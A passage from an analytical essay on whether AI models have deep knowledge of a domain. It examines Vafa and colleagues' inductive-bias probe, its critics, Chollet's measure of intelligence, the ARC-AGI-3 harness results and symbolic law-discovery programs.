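The probabilities are taken over random datasets as well as random pairs of inputs. A learner that always follows the states scores 1 for respecting them, but only about 1/2 for distinguishing them, because the coins for two different pads match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their results so that, in their tables, 1 means perfect and 0 means uninformative. In one sentence of their appendix they reverse this scale, but they add that large values mean a stronger bias towards the state, so the scale in the tables must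 be the intended one.

Neither score means much alone. A learner that gives every input the same answer gets 1 for respecting states and 0 for distinguishing them. A learner that flips a new coin for every input gets about 0 for respecting states and 1 for distinguishing them.

Planets need a more general version, because their positions and speeds vary continuously and two inputs almost never share exactly the same state. For each pair of inputs, the general probe measures how predictable the answer to one is from the answer to the other across the datasets. In the orbit experiment, the measure was

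I(x, x′) = −E[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²],

where the average E runs over datasets. (In general, the experimenter may first apply a function from a chosen family to one of the answers, and may use another measure of error.) She then calculates the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true states and fits only functions that the world model allows. If the network's bias matches the oracle's, pairs that are close for the oracle will be equally close for the network. On a graph of one against the other, the points will lie on the diagonal.

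### A network that predicts orbits

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, so they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a predictor that always repeats the last position.

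Each postulated state was Newtonian, consisting of the planet's position and velocity relative to its star and the masses of both. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a linear function of these quantities, and fine-tuned the network separately on each. The results were far from the diagonal, as the network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits whose states were similar.

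They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this has magnitude

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of solar systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions, a procedure that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. According to one of them, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five don't include the distance at all. When they gave the true states to a simple method that copies from the most similar examples, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

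Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. That conclusion is probably too strong. The five samples were different sets of 1,000 points from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions followed no simple law, the search would probably fit the chance features of each sample and return a different formula each time. The experiment is good evidence that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that the network had several laws.

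Even a model that learned everything it could from these orbits might have failed to recover the force, because the positions contain almost no information about the planet's mass, m₁, although the force is proportional to it. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit when the star is far heavier, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other. For the force formulas, Vafa and colleagues addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance varied within a system. In a separate experiment, they trained a new network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, and gave it two forces from each orbit before asking it to predict the others. This network also did badly, and the search returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, so missing information about the masses can't be the whole explanation.

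### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the simpler probe on the row of lily pads and on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. They tested a transformer and four networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2. The networks received each Othello game only as a list of squares. After training, every network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time in Othello and always on the lily pads.

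The table gives the rescaled scores for five pads and for Othello. The first number in each cell is for a network fine-tuned from random starting weights, and the second is for one already trained to predict moves.

| Network | Pads: respects state | Pads: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
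| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the pads, earlier training improved nearly every score. Scores were high with only two or three pads but fell as the number of pads grew, and the transformer did consistently worse than the other networks. In Othello, training on games made every network except the transformer better at respecting boards, but made all five worse at distinguishing them.

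The loss makes sense if the networks group boards by their legal moves. Training a network to predict legal moves doesn't directly reward it for telling apart two boards that allow the same ones. To check this, Vafa and colleagues calculated the score for distinguishing states separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 on the former and 0.63 on the latter. The other four networks also scored lower on boards with the same legal moves, and all five showed this pattern on the pads, where the three middle pads all allow every move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to draw the whole board, the drawings were often wrong but still had the right legal moves. The grouping is only partial, though, because a network that distinguished boards only by their legal moves would score 0 on pairs that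 share them.

The networks scored low on the probe but could still use what they had learned. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer trained on games got 96% right, compared with 75% for the one that started from random numbers. Something in the first transformer's earlier training helped it judge the board, although the probe had found no improvement in its bias.

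Vafa and colleagues report that the probe predicts success on new tasks, but the ratio they base this claim on doesn't support it. They divide the score for respecting states by one minus the score for distinguishing them, and find correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on three questions about the board. They give these correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations are almost exactly the same size but negative, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. The untrained simple recurrent network greatly affects this result, because its score of 0.99 for distinguishing states gives it a ratio of about 23. But the correlations for the five trained networks alone are also negative, at least for the questions about the majority and the edge squares. The probe may still measure something useful, since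 the score for respecting states does go with higher accuracy when taken alone.

### Do large language models do better?

One objection is that these are small networks trained on very narrow data. Newton knew about falling bodies and the tides, while the transformer was trained only on orbits, so it may be unreasonable to expect it to learn a general idea of force. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* nevertheless presents the orbit experiment as informative about large language models and their potential as a path to artificial general intelligence. Vafa, as quoted by MIT, more modestly says the study tests only whether foundation models have so far made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether they can.

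Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, and the full probe would have been expensive, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers were forces.

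Most of the predictions were poor, although the pattern could be found, at least in the example prompt that Vafa and colleagues print. There, multiplying either of the first two known values by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives about 0.0212. Newton's law was surely in the training data of all three models, so their failure suggests that a model that can state a law won't necessarily apply it to unlabelled numbers. But the test shows little about their inductive bias in general, because it covers one quantity in five systems, and a model could fail because it didn't identify what the numbers represented or because it handled a long list of decimals badly. The result also doesn't carry over to later models.

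### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because its training procedure lacked three simple inductive biases, which they added one at a time.

Spatial smoothness means treating nearby positions as similar. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own set of adjustable numbers, with random starting values. At first, neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated to the network as distant ones, and it had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its bin's numbers had an R² of 0.86. In small experiments on waves, the remaining error, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to

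V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. With ten times as many bins, a network would need about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Using fewer bins helps, but Liu and colleagues preferred to give the network the coordinates themselves, which makes the map unnecessary.

Spatial stability means that small errors don't grow out of control. When a network predicts exact coordinates and uses each prediction as input for the next, its errors accumulate, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that predicted coordinates did better than networks that predicted bins.

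Temporal locality means relying only on the recent past. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which depends on r and the mass of the star. The last two positions are therefore enough to calculate the next one. Liu and colleagues trained some networks that could see 100 past positions and others that could see only two.

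A linear read-out tests what a network has learned by estimating a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, without changing the network. In the networks that took 100 positions as input, it recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only to about 0.9. In those that took two, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Smoothness and stability alone thus produced a network that seems to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, and adding locality produced one that seems to calculate forces, as Newton did. The first made better long-range forecasts because many past positions help to average out noise, so judging deep knowledge by accuracy would favor Kepler's approach over Newton's here.

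The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning summary of *From Kepler to Newton* says that such biases needn't contain much information about the law to be learned. This is fair for smoothness and stability, which would suit many subjects. But Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs exactly two. All their planets also orbited stars of the same mass. In the original data the stars' masses varied, and a star's mass can't be worked out from two positions, so a network would need at least a third. The right amount of locality therefore depends on facts about the domain, which somebody has to supply.

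Another problem with treating these results as an answer to the probe is that Liu and colleagues write that forces failed to emerge in the original network's internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues tested how the network adapted to new tasks. A network could represent forces internally without favouring functions of force when it adapts. The two papers also apply "inductive bias" to different learners. Liu and colleagues changed the bias of the procedure that trains a network from scratch, whereas the probe measures the bias of the trained network when it learns something further. Somebody would have to run the probe on the networks given only two positions to find out whether they favour functions of force.

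A successful read-out also doesn't necessarily show that the network calculated a force to make its forecast. By the formula for r(t + Δt), the acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of three positions. If a network stores the last two positions and an accurate forecast of the next, a linear read-out could recover the components of the force from these alone.

Experimenters have also tried to build in the structure of a Rubik's cube. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports that networks trained explicitly to model the cube represented its state more accurately than networks with standard fine-tuning, and seemed to rely more on that representation when choosing moves. This suggests that changing the training task can have an effect similar to changing the network's memory.

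### Who chooses the states?

The ellipse-fitting networks point to a more general problem with the probe. The experimenter has to postulate a world model, so a network that uses a different but equally good one may get a low score. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify the world model is a limitation, and hope that future methods will construct it from the network's behaviour.

The finite version partly answers this worry, because its scores depend only on whether two inputs have the same state, not on how a network represents the states. A network that numbers the lily pads from right to left can still get a perfect score. Vafa and colleagues see this as an advantage over read-outs of Othello networks, which give different results depending on whether one describes a disc by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

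The orbit version doesn't have this advantage. It used linear functions of position, velocity and mass, which can be complicated functions of an ellipse's dimensions and the planet's place on it. The two descriptions contain the same information about the motion (apart from the planet's own mass), but a learner that favours simple functions of one will generalise from a few examples differently from a learner that favours simple functions of the other. The compression account had the same difficulty with the choice of language. An experimenter could repeat the probe with the dimensions of the ellipse as the postulated state. If the network did well, its failure with Newton's states would show that it represents orbits in Kepler's way, not that it lacks a coherent representation of them.

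### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to the orbit result in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that the network had learned a good deal about forces and that fine-tuning overwrote it. They repeated the experiment and compared fine-tuning all of the network's parameters to predict forces, as Vafa and colleagues had done, with fitting a linear read-out to the frozen network.

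On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the read-out's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, and the fine-tuned network's had a correlation of 0.05. A linear estimate from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing evidently contributed to the read-out's accuracy. Internò and colleagues also found that the internal numbers that changed most during fine-tuning ended up carrying less information about a planet's speed and its distance from the star, but as much as before about mass. The force depends on distance, so losing that information would make force estimates much less accurate.

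They blame the narrowness of the fine-tuning data. In the solar-system data that Vafa and colleagues used, the star's mass was always the same, so fine-tuning did little to preserve the network's general knowledge of the physics. This could explain the poor force estimates in our own solar system. It is a less convincing explanation for the five strange formulas, because those came from fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with stars of many masses. The frozen read-out didn't yield Newton's law either. Symbolic regression on its estimates gave 1/r² plus a term that depended on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in the true law the masses multiply 1/r².

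Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained several networks to simulate an exploding star, and all of them predicted the explosion badly. Read-outs of the total internal energy from the frozen networks correlated with the true values at about 0.2 at most. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, and the average error fell from 140% to 18%. The network presumably learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning, since the correlations were so low before it.

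A defender of the probe can reply that it tests how the network learns, not what a frozen network contains. On this view, if the network loses information about distance when fine-tuned on a few examples, it lacks a bias towards Newton's laws when it learns that way. This is a good reply, but it limits what the probe can establish. A frozen network with a linear read-out is also a learner, and Internò and colleagues found that it did far better with forces. A low score therefore counts against one combination of network and fine-tuning method, and the same network may have a much better bias when it adapts in another way.

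The results also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of Othello examples from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's score for respecting boards fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its score for distinguishing them rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The model went from giving too many boards the same answer to too often giving different answers for the same board.

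## Counterexamples: built-in expertise, luck and exhaustive search

Even a perfect probe could show only that a network does well after a few examples because it has a suitable inductive bias, not that this amounts to deep knowledge. We can test the inductive-bias definition of deep knowledge by looking for systems that meet it but seem to know nothing, and for systems that seem to know a lot but don't meet it.

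### Expertise that somebody built in

A version of the medical program MYCIN could also learn from cases, using the doctors' rules as its prior. In a new hospital, it would need only a handful of patients to adjust to the local infections, because its bias fits medicine. By the definition, it would have deep knowledge. By contrast, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a program less credit for doing well when its makers built in more knowledge.

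His reason is that designers can raise a system's skill without making it any better at handling new problems. One way is to build in knowledge. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes her solution down as a program, the only intelligence involved is hers. Another way is to supply data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move, and responds to every new situation with the move stored for the most similar old one. With enough recorded play it can master any game, but its ability to generalise never improves.

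Chollet therefore measures intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. His "intelligent system" is a learner, A, which returns a predictor for each task. Let s be the shortest predictor that is good enough at the task, K(s) its length in bits, and K(s | A) the length of the shortest program that produces s when it can draw on A. The learner's priors are the share of s that A already contains before training:

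P = [K(s) − K(s | A)] / K(s).

Its experience, E, is the share of s that the training data reveal, counting at each step only what is relevant and new to the learner. The task's generalization difficulty, G, is the share of s that is still missing when one has both A and r, the shortest predictor that does as well as possible on the training data:

G = K(s | r, A) / K(s).

Each task then contributes

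value × skill × G / (P + E)

to the learner's intelligence. Chollet averages this over the courses of training that the learner might receive, with nothing for those that fail, and then over a chosen range of tasks.

Suppose s takes 1,000 bits. A novice starts with 100 and gets the other 900 from examples, while an expert starts with 900 and needs only 100 more. If neither wastes any information, P + E is 1 for both, so with equal skill and the value set to 1, their scores differ only through G. If r leaves the novice 300 bits short and the expert 50, the novice scores 0.3 and the expert 0.05. A learner that started with all 1,000 bits would score zero. The inductive-bias definition instead ranks the expert above the novice, because the expert's prior lets it succeed after fewer examples.

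The best reply is that Chollet is measuring how well somebody learns, while the definition is about how much somebody already understands. Discounting prior knowledge makes sense when measuring the first but not the second. A chemist who forgets all her chemistry may be as intelligent as before, but she knows less chemistry. The MYCIN that learns can therefore have deep knowledge of infections and very little intelligence.

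Chollet discounts only some priors. He separates knowledge about things in the world, such as what counts as an object, from assumptions that guide learning in general, such as the assumption that the world has parts within parts. He wants to control for the knowledge, but writes that the general assumptions "are" intelligence. He concedes that the boundary is subjective, since the brain's navigation system could fall on either side. His formula doesn't make this distinction. P includes everything in the initial learner that shortens the description of s, so a better general assumption about the world raises P just as a stored fact does.

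Another odd result of the formula is that G is zero whenever the simplest rule that fits the examples is also the right one, because r is then the same as s. A pupil who works out from thirty sums how to carry digits would get no credit if carrying were the shortest rule that fitted them. Chollet accepts this because he thinks a task that the simplest rule solves requires no adaptation. But finding that rule can be very hard, and on the compression account, deep knowledge consists of finding it.

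### Two scores for the same model

Chollet's measure can't be computed exactly because K can't be computed in general. His practical substitute is a test that compares the skill of solvers while keeping their priors and experience roughly equal. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three worked examples, and the solver has to infer the rule and draw the correct grid for a new case. The puzzles assume only what people may be born with, including a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

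Models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the original version. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether they have also learned each rule as a skill they can reuse in closely related cases. This also matters for the inductive-bias definition, which requires success across a domain, not just one correct grid.

ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

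More reasoning did not make up for the missing memory. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", which was 34 percentage points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two figures come from different harnesses.

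OpenAI had complained about Sol's low score in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The two settings again retained reasoning and condensed old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same setup for everyone. Both seem right, since a standard setup is fair between companies but may understate what a model can do.

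Other models show similar gaps. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. Strands Agents, a company that makes harness software, reports completing every level with the same model in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. This is the vendor's own figure, so it needs more caution than ARC Prize's.

Which of Astra's scores should count as the model's depends on what the harness contributes, because the model and the harness together make up the learner. As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness contains information about the games, and the adapter mainly provides memory. If a chess player who forgot her reasoning after every move and had to rely on notes began to win once a doctor cured her memory, we wouldn't say the doctor had taught her chess. So we can reasonably credit the model with the 99.9% and regard 62.7% as its score with a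 handicap. If a harness included a maze solver, though, its makers would have supplied part of the expertise.

ARC Prize also counted actions. On 96% of levels, Astra at maximum effort in the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it used 51.7% fewer per level on average. The number of actions indicates how much experience a player needed, which is E in Chollet's formula, but not the player's priors, which are P. Astra may have needed few actions because it learns efficiently or because its training had already covered many similar games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a system with more extensive priors than such a test assumes shouldn't take it, and a model trained on a large share of what people have written surely has more.

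This uncertainty matters much less for the inductive-bias definition. If Astra picks up unfamiliar games quickly because it has learned how games tend to work, it has deep knowledge of games, whatever that implies about its intelligence. But the domain is narrow. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

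### A search that already contained the mechanics

The designers' share is harder to judge when their knowledge is hidden inside the learner, as it is in programs that look for scientific laws. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) describes Langley's BACON, which rediscovered Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and the ideal gas law from measurements. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a more ambitious program in *Science*. It took recordings of moving objects, such as a pendulum hanging from another pendulum, and searched for formulas to describe them. It scored a set of candidate formulas, combined and altered the best ones, and repeated this many times.

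Some of the results were Hamiltonians, formulas that give a system's total energy. Others were Lagrangians, which in simple cases give the energy of motion minus the stored energy. Schmidt and Lipson claimed that their program found them "without any prior knowledge about physics". The 2023 review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* still describes the program that way.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined how the program scored its candidates. Let f be a candidate formula and let x and y be two of the measured quantities. Write f_x and f_y for the rates at which f changes with each of them. For systems with more than two measured quantities, the published score compares dx/dy, as observed in the recording, with

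(f_y + f_x · dx/dy) / (f_x + f_y · dy/dx).

Factoring dx/dy out of the numerator leaves the denominator. The fraction therefore equals dx/dy for every formula, right or wrong, so every formula gets the same score. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this on Schmidt and Lipson's recording of a simple oscillator.

Since the program did find real laws, Hillar and Sommer infer that it used a different score. Their candidate rewards formulas for which

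f_y / f_x ± (dx/dt) / (dy/dt)

is close to zero. Let x be an object's position and y its velocity. With the plus sign, the expression is zero when

f_x · dx/dt + f_y · dy/dt = 0.

A weight on a spring has acceleration −ω²x, where ω depends on the weight and the spring. Its energy per unit of mass is f = ½y² + ½ω²x². The two terms of the equation are then ω²xy and −ω²xy, which cancel, so the energy gets a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer point out that the equation follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard form of the laws of classical mechanics. With the minus sign, the condition amounts in special cases to Newton's second law. They conclude that the laws of physics were built into the score, and that the claim to have used no prior knowledge appears to be false. This might also explain why the program found the Hamiltonian of the double pendulum but not its Lagrangian, which the minus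 sign can't pick out.

*Science* rejected their comment, and their account of the score is a reconstruction. The account is also stronger for some systems than for others. If an object has only one position and one velocity, the equation just means that f doesn't change over time, so the only assumption built into the search was that something stays constant. With several moving parts, a quantity can stay constant overall even if the terms for one part don't cancel. A score that requires the terms for a single part to cancel therefore has more specific mechanics built in.

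If Hillar and Sommer are right, the program did well because its bias favoured the kind of function that holds in mechanics, so it has deep knowledge under the definition. The definition covers only whether a system has knowledge, not who deserves credit for it. Many people will object that the knowledge was Schmidt and Lipson's, but a student who learns about the conservation of energy from her teacher still knows it, although she deserves no credit for discovering it.

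We can still estimate the designers' share by comparing the program with the same search run on a score that rewards only accurate forecasts. The difference in performance measures what the special score contributed. Whatever the program achieves beyond its designers' assumptions comes from the data, and here that was a good deal, since the score doesn't specify which formula is conserved for a given pendulum. We can make the same comparison for the two-position memory that Liu and colleagues gave their orbit networks.

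### A bias that fits by luck

A bias might also fit a domain by accident. Suppose a factory sets its networks' starting numbers by tossing coins, and one network happens to start with a bias toward shift ciphers. Given one letter of a coded message, it decodes the rest, whatever the shift. This network meets the definition, but ciphers had no influence on its bias. Philosophers usually deny that people know things they are right about by coincidence, such as the time when they read it correctly from a stopped clock.

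However, the clock is wrong an hour later, while the network goes on decoding messages. The definition excludes systems like the clock because it averages over many tasks, but it doesn't exclude a system that arose by luck and remains reliable.

We could exclude the lucky network by requiring that the bias fits the domain because something about the domain shaped it. Evolution, training and design can all meet this condition. Chollet says evolution can write very little information into genes, because the information must affect survival and stay true for long enough, so he expects people's innate knowledge to be modest and largely shared with other primates. But the fit of this innate bias is no coincidence, since a different environment would have produced a different bias.

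This condition has unattractive results. Suppose a firm trains another network on thousands of ciphers and it ends up with exactly the same numbers as the lucky one. The two networks would always give the same answers by the same steps, yet only the trained one would have deep knowledge. The condition also doesn't rule out shortcuts, since a learner that came to rely on stickers through experience on earlier islands would satisfy it. It is also unclear whether design counts when the designers don't realise what they have built in, as may have happened to Schmidt and Lipson.

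A better reply is to treat a bias's history as evidence that the bias fits, not as part of what deep knowledge is. This evidence matters a lot when the test is short, but hardly at all when it is long enough. Suppose one in a million of the factory's networks has a fitting bias and the rest guess. The factory gives each network ten yes-or-no questions about new messages. A guesser answers all ten correctly with probability 1/1,024, so about a thousand guessers get a perfect score for every network with a fitting bias. A network with a perfect score therefore has only a 0.1% chance of having a fitting bias. If training gives half of all networks a fitting bias, a trained network with the same score has a 99.9% chance. After thirty correct answers, the chance is also 99.9% for a network from the factory, because a guesser gets all thirty right only about once in a billion attempts.

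The definition is probably better without the historical condition. A defender of the condition could say that the argument above only concerns how we find out whether a network has knowledge, and that the lucky network merely has a useful disposition while the trained one has learned something. Only the trained network has learned about ciphers, but the two networks are identical, so it seems odd to say that only one of them grasps how a cipher works.

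### Solvers that prefer no hypothesis

Some systems are right without any apparent bias. The noughts-and-crosses solver can search every possible game in a moment, because there are at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways to fill the board in turn. A proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it if every line follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. Neither system generalises from examples or prefers one hypothesis to another.

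The argument that every successful learner needs a bias doesn't apply here, because it concerns answers that the available information doesn't determine. The rules of noughts and crosses determine the best move in every position, and the rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid, so these systems need only deduction rather than induction.

How we judge the game solver depends largely on whether it receives the rules as input or has them built in. One program could take the rules of any small game as input and then search. It would contain no information specific to noughts and crosses and would play a newly invented game equally well, so it seems to have no deep knowledge of noughts and crosses, only a method for finding moves. If a program instead has the rules written into it, those rules are its inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, because its move follows from the position only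 when they are added. This program contains true information about the game, but its makers supplied that information and there is nothing left to learn.

The solver establishes, for every move, whether that move can force a win. A good human player sees when a move creates two threats at once. The solver has no concept of a double threat because it has enough time to do without one, so the missing concept is not a good reason to say that neither program understands the game.

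Exhaustive search would run out of time in larger domains. Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. A computer that had examined 10¹⁸ games per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not search every game to its end, so it relied on rules for judging unfinished games that its makers developed with the help of strong players. This argument about time parallels Shieber's argument about storage. In a domain too large for exhaustive search, a system that gives good answers by a deadline must have some way of finding the possibilities worth examining, and this selectivity is a kind of bias.

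Deep Blue's method didn't generalise beyond similar games. Chollet describes it as a system of hard-coded priors and thinks chess turned out to be a poor test of intelligence, because a program can win without the general abilities that people use. It is a more modest claim that Deep Blue had deep knowledge of chess. The definition of deep knowledge doesn't strictly apply to it, because it didn't learn during a match, but its rules for judging positions contained a lot of information about which ones lead to a win.

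The proof checker is a harder case. Its steps correspond exactly to what makes a proof valid, and it is right about every proof. It seems to have a complete grasp of validity if anything does, and under the mechanism account it has one. The inductive-bias definition doesn't apply to the checker, because the checker learns nothing. A defender of the definition can reply that the checker can't find a proof, and that mathematicians value a sense of which approaches might work. That sense does involve bias, but it is knowledge of how to find proofs rather than of what a proof is. The definition is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out knowledge that a system applies by deduction alone.

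Models that reason at length before answering combine search and inductive bias. In one additional test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs while it played. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against the game. The route finder searches much as the noughts-and-crosses solver does. But Astra had to work out from a few moves that there were patrols and how they moved. Many other rules would have fitted those moves, so inferring the right ones required an inductive bias.

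The action counts support this division. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need much more exploration than people, even in games the models solved, and reports that brute-force methods still do. Astra needed less exploration than most people, so it can't have found the rules by trying everything in the game. It may have considered many possibilities in its reasoning, which uses no actions.

Measuring how much this hidden search contributes would require giving a reference learner with a weaker bias the same examples and computing time. If the weaker learner caught up, Astra's advantage would come from search. Comparing effort levels within a single model is less informative, because the model's bias also affects how it uses the extra time. In the Standard harness, Astra's score didn't even rise steadily with effort. It was 35.2% with no reasoning effort, 17.5% with low effort and 62.7%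 with the maximum.

### Data against bias

Another objection is that inductive bias is real but unimportant. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into AI systems, and that this helped for a while, but that general methods that use growing computing power, above all search and learning, then did much better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He regards Deep Blue as a victory for massive search, although Chollet uses it to illustrate built-in knowledge. Others go further and conclude from the success of deep learning that inductive biases matter far less than people used to think, and that a model's behaviour depends mostly on its data.

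The extra loss from a poor prior is bounded by a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence is. If a message uses a shift cipher, the bound is about 84 bits higher for somebody who considers every rearrangement of the alphabet than for somebody who expects a shift. That difference is large for a ten-letter message, but over a million letters it is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per letter. The effect of different biases therefore shrinks as the data grow, provided the learners give the truth some reasonable weight.

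But they don't fade for a learner that can't generalise. The learner that only memorises papayas is no better at judging new ones after a million tastings. More data help only if something in the learner connects the fruit it has tasted to the fruit it hasn't. Learning from data requires both data and bias, so the two aren't rival explanations of what a model does.

It may also be impossible to get enough data. Chollet cites a car-driving network for which 30 million training situations were not enough. He argued that the deep learning models of 2019 worked rather like his program that copies the move from the most similar situation, and so needed closely spaced examples. He accepted that later methods might generalise more strongly. Astra succeeded in unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people need, which is evidence that later methods do generalise more strongly.

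Sutton's lesson is about where a good bias comes from. Speech recognition systems that learned their biases from recordings did better than those built on hand-written rules. Pretraining, the broad first stage of training, also gives a model a bias learned from data. It requires an enormous amount of data, but the model can then learn a new task from a few examples, because what it learned in pretraining serves as its bias. The Othello transformer of Vafa and colleagues is a small-scale example, since its earlier training on games helped it learn to answer new questions about the board.

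People who say that data matter more than bias are usually talking about the training procedure, and they may well be right about that. The inductive-bias definition applies to the trained model, whose bias can come from data. But a bias learned from data will also fit the accidents in those data, as GPT-4's trouble with rare shifts illustrates.

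## Looking inside: general mechanisms and collections of heuristics

The mechanism account applies to the proof checker and the two calculators, but the inductive-bias account doesn't, because none of them learns. On the mechanism account, a predictor has deep knowledge of a domain if it produces its answers with an internal model that mirrors the domain's structure, regardless of how well it would learn from new examples.

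To make "mirrors" exact, let U be a change that can happen in the domain, taking a state s to the state U(s). A predictor mirrors this change if it has an internal state h(s) for every s and an internal operation V such that

h(U(s)) = V(h(s)).

For the calculator that carries digits, s is a number, h(s) is its string of digits, U adds 7, and V applies the carrying rule with 7 as the second number. Adding 7 and then writing down the digits gives the same result as writing down the digits and then applying the rule.

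The equation doesn't exclude the calculator with stored sums, because looking up an answer is also an operation that gives the right digits. The account therefore also needs the condition that V can't just be a list of cases. This condition is hard to apply because many real systems fall between a list and a single rule.

### Causal models and compiled rules

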